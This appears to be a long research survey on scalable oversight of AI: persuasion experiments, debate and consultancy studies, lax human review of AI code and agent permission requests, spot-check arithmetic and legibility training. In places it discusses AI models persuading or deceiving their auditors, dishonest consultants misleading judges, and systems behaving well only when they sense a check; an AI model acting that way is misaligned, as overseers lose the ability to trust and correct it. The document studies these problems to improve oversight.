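The feedback here is information about the expert, not a reply to the expert's report. A favorable assessment makes the employee want ambitious projects more, which widens the disagreement and makes the report less informative. An unfavorable assessment narrows the disagreement and makes the report more informative. In one example, with bias measured on the same scale as for the flood wall, the bias is 0.17 without an assessment and the employee can send two distinct messages. After an unfavorable assessment, the bias falls to 0.07 and the employee can send three. After a favorable one, it rises to 0.27 and the report conveys no information.

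If both assessments are equally likely, the manager's average squared error about the project rises from 0.049 to 0.052. The manager still gains overall, because knowing the employee's potential improves the decision more than the poorer report harms it. In another of their examples, the assessments lead to the same two biases, but potential matters less for choosing the right project. If 40% of employees in that example have high potential, revealing the employee's potential leaves the manager worse off.

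Kishishita and Tsujita proved that the firm should reveal the whole assessment if the disagreement is very small, because the employee's report stays informative, and also if it is very large, because the report is uninformative anyway. For disagreements in between, the firm may do better to reveal only part of the assessment or none of it. These results assume that the employee and manager always settle on the most informative equilibrium.

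### Persuasion in conversation

Recipients in these models may learn little, but they know the expert's bias and correct for it, so the expert can't mislead them on average. Real people may not correct for it, and in a conversation the expert can find out which arguments persuade them.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far different persuaders could move people's opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting six turns and 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned person or AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

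Ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points relative to the control group, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants raised it by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after choosing the positions themselves and spending about eight paid hours researching them. The AI systems raised it by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The AI's lead was larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

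The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, even though the conversations had as many turns as before. So the lead seems to have come from supplying more information faster. A final study measured behavior instead of opinion, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

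None of this shows that conversation persuades better than text, because nobody read a fixed text. A long article can also supply a lot of information quickly. But the AI that wrote short, slow messages could still respond to each participant, and it moved opinion as much as the trained debaters did. To isolate the effect of adapting to the listener, researchers could show new participants a transcript of someone else's conversation, so that they read the same arguments but not ones fitted to them. Experiments on consultancy, in which a judge may question an AI that argues for one answer, come closer to this comparison.

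Being easy to persuade is a problem for an overseer, whichever medium causes it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

### Which assumptions hold for AI systems

Much of this setting also applies to AI systems. An AI system may know more than the recipient about whether its plan will work, it can send messages with almost no effort, and the recipient often can't check everything it says. But the assumption that the recipient knows the expert's bias is much harder to defend. The town knows that the engineer wants 10 extra centimeters and why. Someone who reads a plan from an AI system may not know whether the system has any aim besides helping, or in which direction that aim would push the plan.

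How well a recipient does by simply believing the expert depends heavily on the size of the bias. If the engineer exaggerates by 10 centimeters, up to the maximum of one meter, a trusting town has an average squared error of 0.009, which is lower than it could get from any equilibrium conversation. If the engineer exaggerates by 50 centimeters, the error is 0.167, twice what it would be if the town ignored the message. Trusting the engineer becomes worse than ignoring the message at a bias of about 33 centimeters, so a town that doesn't know the bias can't tell which is better.

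Equilibrium play is also doubtful, because it requires each side to have worked out how the other behaves, and a person who meets a new AI system has had little chance to do that. Even if both sides reached an equilibrium, it could be one in which the recipient ignores the expert and the expert has no reason to say anything useful. Such an equilibrium always exists. For the lottery to deter exaggeration, the expert must also anticipate the risk and care about the wall that results. The same holds for the threat of a random audit.

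An AI system whose training rewarded it whenever people accepted its plans might favor acceptance whatever the facts, rather than have a fixed bias of this kind. An engineer who always wanted the highest possible wall could tell the town nothing, since the engineer would send the same message after every reading. But Wolitzky describes a case in which an expert like this can still be informative. A seller has two products, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to a buyer who will buy at most one. The buyer learns nothing from praise for both, but the seller earns the same from either and so has no reason to lie about which is better. Once the buyer knows which is better, they can expect that product to be worth 2/3 instead of 1/2. If the value of not buying is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

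By the same reasoning, a recipient might learn more by asking an AI system which of two plans is better than by asking whether one plan is good. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, because it requires the seller to be exactly indifferent between the two sales. An AI system that slightly prefers one plan could rank it first for that reason, and the recipient would see only the ranking.

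## Experiments on judging AI answers from a fixed text or by live questioning

Since 2022, researchers have measured how well people and weaker AI systems can judge an expert whose aims they don't know. The judge could question the expert in some experiments and had only a text in others.

Most of the experiments have the same design. A judge chooses between two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. The judge can't answer the question alone, because it concerns a story the judge hasn't read or a subject the judge hasn't studied. One or two experts who have the story or know the subject argue for an answer. The researchers know which answer is right, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

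Many of the questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. One advocate wrote that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the other wrote that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. A judge who can't search the story has only these two confident statements to go on, and might want to ask for the line in which a bounty hunter appears.

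### Consultancy and open consultancy

In consultancy, one expert argues for an answer and a judge may question the expert. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert is right 50% of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a worst case of a common way to train AI systems, in which people rate answers they may be unable to check. Such training can reward answers that only sound right.

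In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger coined the term in 2024 for a procedure that also trains the expert to make its choice convincing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that later experiments usually leave out this training. If the expert is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it is also right 75% of the time. Questioning the expert improves on this only if the wrong answers the judge corrects outnumber the right answers the judge rejects.

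### Written arguments that did not help

The earliest of these experiments used only fixed text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had defended.

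The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story to answer each question. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations for both answers. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve their results further. In a survey afterward, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so the same group tested whether a reply would help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counterargument to each side and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges answered 72.2% of the questions correctly and 20.7% wrongly with arguments and counterarguments, and 74.8% correctly and 17.5% wrongly with only quotations. They abstained on the rest. These differences were small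 enough to be due to chance. The arguments still made no reliable difference when a change in the bonuses made abstaining more attractive.

The judges in both experiments could look at the story, so they may have had little need for the arguments. They also could not ask the advocates questions.

### Judges who could ask

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the judge ask questions. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both experts and judges. Software marked genuine quotations from the story, so the judge could trust at least those words. After each round, the judge could question the experts and then either end the session or give up a few points for another round. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge had the same amount to read in both procedures.

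Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The consultancies were also longer, averaging 4 rounds compared with 2.7. The scoring rule penalized extra rounds and misplaced confidence, and under it the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by ending the session at the start and calling both answers equally likely.

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning did bring out the evidence in some sessions, but a judge who has never seen the story doesn't know what to ask for. In a debate, the opponent could simply quote the evidence.

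Debates could fail because the judge asked too little. In a quarter of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could expose a lie in the other's opening statement.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They were right more often when GPT-4 was a dishonest consultant (87%) than when it was an honest one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught the dishonest consultant in clumsy lies or got it to produce evidence for the other side, and questioning would have helped with both. But AI systems can now out-argue champion debaters, so a current system would probably be harder to catch.

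Michael and colleagues list three changes from Parrish and colleagues' experiments: judges could ask questions, debates could run longer, and judges could no longer skim the story. They made all three at once, so their better results don't show whether the questions helped. Comparing their debates with their consultancies doesn't isolate the effect of questions either, because judges could ask them in both.

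### The same debate with and without questions

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy. The experts were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which drafted each argument 16 times so that another copy could pick the most persuasive draft. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no expert.

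In static debate, the judge read a finished three-round transcript and chose an answer. In interactive debate, the judge could also comment after each round or question either debater. Judges were equally accurate in both. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. They collected 953 judgments in this phase, about 200 for each procedure, so they could easily have missed a difference of five or six percentage points.

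They also compared two forms of consultancy, both of which involved questioning the consultant. In the static form, GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions and a person judged from the transcript. In the interactive form, the person asked the questions. This comes close to comparing having a conversation with reading someone else's, which the persuasion experiments did not do. Recchia and colleagues describe the difference in results as small, so a judge may lose little by reading someone else's questioning. Readers of the tangram transcripts lost much more, but unlike the tangram players, a consultant writes for someone who has never seen what the words describe.

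With language models as judges, questions from GPT-4 Turbo lowered accuracy in debate. Extra rounds, up to six, did not improve accuracy in debate but did in consultancy, because consultants who defended wrong answers became less persuasive as the rounds went on. This is the best evidence in the study that continued questioning can expose a liar who has no opponent. But the additional text and quotations the judge received in each round may have helped even without the questions.

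### Quotations, two sides and replies

Most of debate's advantage must come from something other than questions, possibly quotations. Khan and colleagues gave AI judges debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because an advocate for a wrong answer can lie more easily in its own words. The online workers studied by Parrish and colleagues had also benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

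The second candidate is hearing both sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model to win debates against copies of itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that had learned from earlier human verdicts, and it could not ask questions. It judged four procedures, each of which gave it a little more than the one before:

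- With one consultant, it was right 68% of the time.
- With one consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged, it was right 72% of the time.
- With the same two consultants' arguments side by side, it was right 75% of the time.
- With two debaters who could answer each other, it was right 77% of the time.

Debate beat a single consultant by nine percentage points, and seven of those points appeared before any expert had replied to another. The other two may not come from the replies either, since judges did just as well with one-turn debates, in which neither debater had seen the other's argument, as with two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent made the model a more useful advocate. After training, its speeches contained about twice as many quoted words as before. The model trained as a consultant quoted less, and nearly all the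 quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first.

An opposing side can also help judges who start with opinions of their own. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy also made those who stayed wrong more confident.

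### When the judge can see the whole problem

An opponent can easily help a judge who hasn't read the story by quoting the decisive line. But with many plans, the recipient has the full text and still can't tell whether the plan would work. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) let weak AI judges ask questions between rounds and tested them on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding and logic. According to Arnesen and colleagues, debate helped with reading comprehension but not with the other tasks.

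Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. In their debates, one AI system solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another, the critic, says whether it is solved correctly. A weaker AI judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and gives a verdict. Of the tasks in these experiments, judging a program is the closest to judging a plan, because programs and plans are both lists of steps that either work or don't.

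Elasky and colleagues compared judging with a critic to open consultancy, in which the first system defends its solution without one. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and had no effect in the other two.

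The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections, for example by working through an input that the critic said would make the program fail. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of the pairs that gained nothing. The judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one, where it mostly summarized what the critic had said.

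In the pairs that gained, judges did as well after the critic's opening statement as after a full exchange, and reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect in a preliminary test with one of the models. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come from extra text alone. If this holds for plans, a recipient could get most of the benefit of a debate from the plan and one independent written review, as long as the reviewer is competent and the recipient checks the objections.

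### When the expert chooses its own answer

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than those who exchanged one or none. They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, which requires no skill at questioning. People also tend to have longer conversations about hard questions, so the pattern doesn't show that the conversations made people less accurate.

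The researchers then ran two studies on subjects most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, which was interactive, each of 192 people answered four questions, talked to a GPT-3.5 model about each for as long as they liked, and answered again. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

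Talking to the model raised the participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. The model was wrong on 192 questions, and the participants got 72 of these right. But they got about 100 wrong of the 576 questions it had answered correctly.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people overcame the model's mistake. In 40 of them, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In 20 others, the model supported the right answer at some point. The rest included slips, lucky guesses and one participant who broke the rules by consulting an outside source. Looking for contradictions is a real skill, but it would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or lies carefully.

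Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This brought no clear overall gain: their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Reading the arguments did help on questions the model had answered wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. They report a similar pattern in Kenton and colleagues' study, where an opponent helped AI judges when the expert had chosen the wrong answer but made them less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

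In the second study, people judged a fixed text. GPT-4 wrote out an answer with its reasoning, and 106 freelancers then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. For a question about whether a Lojban sentence used the verb for "cry" or "scream", the list included both verbs.

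The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They seem to have counted every detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

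Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than any of the 106 participants in the main study, though two others were right only 50% and 58% of the time. An average from ten people is imprecise, but it provides no evidence that reading the expert's answer first made research more accurate.

The interactive study produced 71% and the static one 74%, but we can't tell from this how useful questioning is, because the studies also differed in their participants, model, time allowed and internet access.

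### Experts who may change their minds

In all the debates with assigned answers, the experts had to keep defending those answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that allowed two AI experts to concede. The researchers collected 620 difficult exam questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. In a debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the premise or step they disagreed on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's after every turn.

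Weak AI judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after a debate between two experts and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. They could have matched the debate result by picking one of the experts at random. They were right 57.0% of the time when the experts wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, so debating made the experts less useful, on average, than writing separately.

The judges contributed almost nothing to the better result. The experts nearly always ended in agreement, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always taking the first answer of whichever expert was more accurate on that set of questions would have been right 64.6% of the time. With stronger judges, disagreement resolution did slightly worse than debate. It also relies on experts who are trying to find the truth, since two experts who share an error or a bad aim can agree on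 a wrong answer, and the judge will accept it.

### What nobody has separated

The table shows which kinds of interaction each study allowed.

| Study | Judge | Could the judge ask questions? | Did the experts answer each other? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 people | No | No | Quotations helped, arguments did not |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 people | No | Once | 72.2% correct with arguments, 74.8% without |
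| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, who also served as experts | Yes | In debate | Human experts: debate 84%, consultancy 74%. GPT-4: 78% and 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people | In the interactive versions | In debate | Debate 88%, consultancy 78%; questions made no difference in debate |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI | Yes | In debate | Debate helped with reading comprehension, little elsewhere |
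| Arnesen and colleagues | AI | No | In debate | Debate 77%, two consultants side by side 75%, one consultant 68% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 people | Yes | No | 71%, compared with 75% for the model alone |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 people | No | No | 73% with a research list, 74% without |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI | Only in a preliminary test | In debate | A critic helped in three of five pairs; further replies added nothing |
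| Jiang and colleagues | AI | No | Yes | Disagreement resolution 62.1%, separate arguments 57.0%, debate 49.2% |

Only Khan and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues in a preliminary test, varied whether the judge could ask questions while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Neither found that allowing questions helped. But in a debate, an opponent is already looking for weak points, so the judge may have few left to find by asking questions.

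None of these studies made the same comparison for a single expert with no opponent, which is the usual situation for someone receiving a plan. That test would need three groups of judges: one that reads the expert's case with no questions, one that reads a transcript of someone else's questions, and one that asks its own. All three would need the same number of words and quotations. Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiment had the last two groups but not the first.

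The tasks also leave little room for the misunderstandings that replies prevented in the Lego experiment, because the judge knows what the two answers are and only has to pick one. The recipient of a real plan may have left out something the expert needs to know. Michael and colleagues note that the right answer to a real user's question can depend on the user's situation and goals, which the AI systems may have to ask about before answering. In QuALITY, the right answer is the one the question's writer marked, so the judge has no such information to give the experts.

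## AI plans and outputs that nobody questions

The judges in these experiments only had to decide which answer was right, but most people who use AI systems are trying to get something else done. Although they can nearly always reply to a chatbot or stop an agent (an AI system that carries out actions by itself), they often accept the output and move on. An output is unchecked if somebody acts on it without questioning or testing it.

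Such an output is like the pump instructions on a sheet of paper. The AI system gets no reply, so it can't find out that a phrase was ambiguous or that the user forgot to mention a requirement. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that has to fix a bug in a program and may break compatibility with older software, neglect the tests, or remove an unrelated function. A question about any of these could expose the mistake before anyone installed the fix.

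An AI output that nobody questions may be even worse than a sheet. The writer of a sheet knows that readers can't ask questions, and can add diagrams and tests to compensate. A chatbot writes for someone who can reply, so it may leave out details that it would supply on request, and a user who never asks won't get them.

### Code that nobody reads

Some outputs go unquestioned because nobody reads them, some because the reader finds nothing to ask, and some because a person approves them out of habit after barely looking. These cases need different remedies, since clearer writing doesn't help when nobody opens the text. The record shows a gap when an output wasn't read, but it doesn't distinguish habitual approval from careful approval.

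*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports how review changed at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The company reached its target after ten months, and by then it labeled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

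The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Reviewers commented on 39% of the changes at the start and 21% at the end. Throughout, they approved about half without commenting. The data can't show how many of these approvals followed a careful reading.

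The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after. There was far more code afterward, so reviewers questioned a smaller share of it.

Losing these questions did no obvious damage. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that their measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain, which reviewers might have found by asking questions.

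The companies that build AI systems face the same problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

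### Approval by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure from the company, 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. To measure how carefully users check the requests, someone has to plant a command that they should refuse.

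In an Anthropic evaluation with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

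The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated check that replaces these requests. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that answering repeated requests makes people less attentive. If people get 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one, approving without reading saves them time and almost always turns out fine.

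Users treat plans differently from permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They see a plan before the work starts, when they are still thinking about what they want, while a permission request interrupts work already under way. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show how well they spot faulty plans.

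Experienced users still pay attention to what an AI agent does. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study in which these users approved fewer steps one at a time but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, as long as mistakes look unusual.

### Choosing a plan by reading it

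People who do read a plan may still be poor judges of it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them more. In Planorama, an interface built for the study, 126 people worked on multi-step math and trivia questions. Each of the 300 questions had two plans written by language models. Participants picked the plan they expected to be more useful, then followed one of the two, chosen at random, with a calculator or a search engine. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

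A plan counted as more helpful if it led to faster and more accurate answers, after adjusting for each person's skill. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Choosing at random would give 50%. Individuals also did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the one they had rejected, so differences in personal taste don't explain the result.

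In one problem, people had to work out how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game, given the total points for 15 games and the number of other shots per game. Most people preferred a plan that used the totals and divided by 15 at the end. The other plan divided the points by 15 first, which kept the numbers small. People who followed the popular plan were right 30% of the time, while everyone who followed the other plan was right.

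Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent to follow the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. A reviewer who checked these plans only for errors would have approved many of them, but an expert watching the work could have seen where it went wrong.

Each question had a three-minute limit, and the difference between two plans was sometimes small, so people might be better at choosing between plans for a larger project. But the result matters for training, because developers often reward AI systems for responses that people prefer. Balepur and colleagues tested six reward models, which are programs that score responses during training, and found that they picked the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time. Training on these scores could produce plans that people like to read but that help them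 no more than the alternatives.

### Editing the plan and stepping in

Giving people some control over the plan doesn't necessarily help them see its faults. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and planning a trip to Japan. One group could edit the assistant's plan before it started, another could approve or correct each action as it worked, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

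Three of the six plans had faults. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted a faulty one, depending on the task and group. Participants who could edit the plans judged them no more accurately than those who couldn't. On average, editing made the plans slightly worse, partly because people changed correct plans. Editing did help with the currency task, where the original plan put two transactions into one step and the assistant carried out only one. Nobody got both transactions done with the original plan, but 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

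Correcting the assistant during the work clearly helped in only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but while carrying it out the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading the plan beforehand. Participants who could step in got a correct result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't.

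Participants who could step in specified an action themselves more often (445 times) than they gave the assistant written feedback (254 times). Involvement also took more effort, and across all six tasks it did not reliably improve the results. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are out of date. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes aren't necessarily easier to see, so people may still have trouble recognizing a plausible but faulty plan.

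He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, gave people a more detailed view. Thirteen employees of a research lab supervised plans that divided a question among several AI agents. A diagram showed each subtask and which results it needed from the others. Participants could edit the diagram, write to the AI system that made the plan, or run one subtask and inspect the result. They knew their job was to repair the plan and find the right answer.

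Ten of the 13 participants inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Of their 178 written messages, 169 told the planner what to change, even though it might have found a better fix. The other nine described a problem and left the correction to the planner.

These participants used language models every day and said they usually verified the answers. Yet as the sessions went on, they began to accept plausible results without checking them, and their trust in the AI-assisted editing tools grew. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, including training and questionnaires. Someone who supervises agents for a whole working day would have much longer to get tired.

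Once a fault is found, it must also be repaired. In a separate test with faulty plans for math problems, the revised plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the planner saw and rewrote the whole plan, but 54.5% of the time when it saw and revised only the part that needed changing, because a repaired part may no longer fit the steps around it.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

When an AI system writes more than people can read, they can still read a random sample. If a fraction *r* of the outputs is bad, a sample of *n* contains at least one bad output with probability

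1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If 1% of outputs are bad, a sample of 100 will contain at least one bad output 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. If one in 10,000 is bad, that chance falls to 1%. To have a 95% chance of including a bad output, the reviewer would need to sample about 300 outputs in the first case and 30,000 in the second. Finding no bad outputs in a sample of 100 is therefore weak reassurance, because this would still happen about 5% of the time if 3% of all outputs were bad.

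The reviewer also has to recognize a bad output. If 1% of outputs are bad, a reviewer who samples 100 and is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, would have only a 13% chance of noticing anything wrong. A reviewer with a small sample and no other work to finish should do better, which is a reason to check a few outputs carefully instead of glancing at all of them.

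Sampling works well for small harms that recur. Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 customer emails a month and gets 1% of them wrong. If the company samples 100 answers a month, it has about a 95% chance of sampling at least one wrong answer within three months. By then about 300 customers will have received a wrong answer, but the company can apologize, correct the answers and fix the system to prevent further mistakes.

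Suppose each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a company's only copy of its records. Over 10,000 plans, there is a 63% chance of at least one such plan, and a reviewer who samples 1% of the plans has a 1% chance of picking any particular one. Finding it after it was carried out would not bring the records back. A plan that can do irreversible damage therefore needs its own check before anyone carries it out, however good the earlier plans were. The lunar robot followed this rule for its irreversible steps.

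Bodkin and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to their proposed comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people understand too little, any release that depends on the work has to wait. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but could easily miss the most important project, so Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some projects for their importance or for signs of poor review.

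### When the prospect of a check deters

A spot check can also affect outputs that nobody examines, if their author knows that any of them might be next. Suppose a dishonest author gains *g* from a bad output that goes unnoticed and loses *L* if someone catches it. If *q* is the chance that someone both checks the output and catches the problem, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*g*.

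If a reviewer checks one output in five and recognizes 89% of the bad ones, the chance *q* of catching a bad output is about 18%. To deter bad outputs, the loss from being caught then has to be at least 4.6 times the gain from going undetected. If the reviewer checks carelessly and recognizes only 13.6%, *q* falls to 2.7% and the loss has to be about 36 times the gain.

The author must also expect the check, care about the loss and be unable to tell which outputs the reviewer will pick. The author doesn't know about honest mistakes, so the prospect of a check can reduce them only by making the author more careful.

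Bodkin and colleagues expect comprehension audits to make people check AI work more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify an automated system's output. The audits would put pressure on the person who accepted the AI's work, and that person could prepare most easily by questioning the AI before accepting the work. Auditing a few projects could therefore lead to conversations with the AI about many others, though the audits are so far only a proposal.

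An AI system has no job or bonus to lose, but its developers can penalize the bad outputs they catch during training and hope that it then behaves well in general. If the system can tell when someone is checking, though, it may learn to behave well only then.

### Whether checked behavior predicts the rest

The same difficulty affects any conclusion people draw from tests. During evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, some AI models have voiced suspicion that they were being tested. Good behavior under suspicion is weaker evidence of how a system behaves when it believes the task is real. Suspecting a test isn't misconduct, though, and a system that always suspected one might behave the same way on real tasks.

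A random sample of real work largely avoids this problem. If the reviewer chooses which outputs to examine only after the system has finished them, the system can't tell which ones will be checked, like the student who locks away 100 answers before the professor draws ten numbers. But the sample must cover every kind of work. If a company always checks code and never checks emails, it learns little about the emails from finding no problems in the code.

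Reviewers can also learn only from what they can judge. If an AI system writes a persuasive but false report about a subject the reviewers don't understand, they will count it as a good output, and they will make the same error when they review a larger random sample.

### Substitutes for a conversation

One way to give users who won't ask questions some of what a conversation would have provided is to train AI systems to write text that is easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model to judge solutions and a larger one to write correct solutions that the small model would accept. They also trained the larger model to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the small one became harder to fool.

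As training went on, people with little time got better at judging the solutions the model wrote to be helpful and worse at judging those it wrote to deceive. Training of this kind can therefore make it easier to see that an honest plan is correct, but it does not make the plan's author honest. It also can't reveal that the user left something out of the request. Finally, the training relied on problems with known answers, which most plans don't have.

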